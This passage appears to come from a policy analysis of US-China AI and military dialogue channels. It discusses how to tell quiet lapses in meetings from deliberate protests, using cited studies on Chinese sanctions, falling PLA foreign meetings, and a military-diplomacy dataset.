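No official AI channel has yet gone through a military crisis, and the incident channel has faced no known test at all.

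A lapse can also be hard to tell from a suspension, because a government can stop attending without saying why. *Just Do It* (2024) found that China often imposes economic sanctions without announcing them, so that it can deny them. China does announce sanctions over arms sales to Taiwan, because it can plausibly defend those under the national security exception in world trade rules. Beijing may treat dialogues similarly, announcing its protests over Taiwan but quietly letting meetings lapse over chips. If so, the contrast between Taiwan and chips in the table would partly reflect what Beijing chooses to publicise. The missing second round at Geneva could be an example, though there is no direct evidence that it was a protest.

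An American whose Chinese counterpart stopped replying in 2025 could easily have made the opposite mistake and taken the silence for a protest. Senior Chinese officers held 86 meetings with foreign counterparts in 2024 and only 53 in 2025, according to *From Pandemic to Purges* (Saunders and King, 2026), which uses a dataset from the US National Defense University. Saunders and King attribute the fall mainly to purges, since officers under investigation are usually not allowed to travel or meet foreigners. Even with the full dataset, they can't say why Dong skipped the Singapore conference in 2025. He may have wanted to promote China's own forum or been reluctant to meet Hegseth.

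*Diplomats in Camouflage* (2026) may make better evidence possible. It introduces a dataset that lists each of China's public military meetings from 2000 to 2023. Researchers could compare the meetings in the months before and after each arms sale to Taiwan, and use China's meetings with other countries to account for the effects of purges and pandemics. They would still need another source for unanswered calls.
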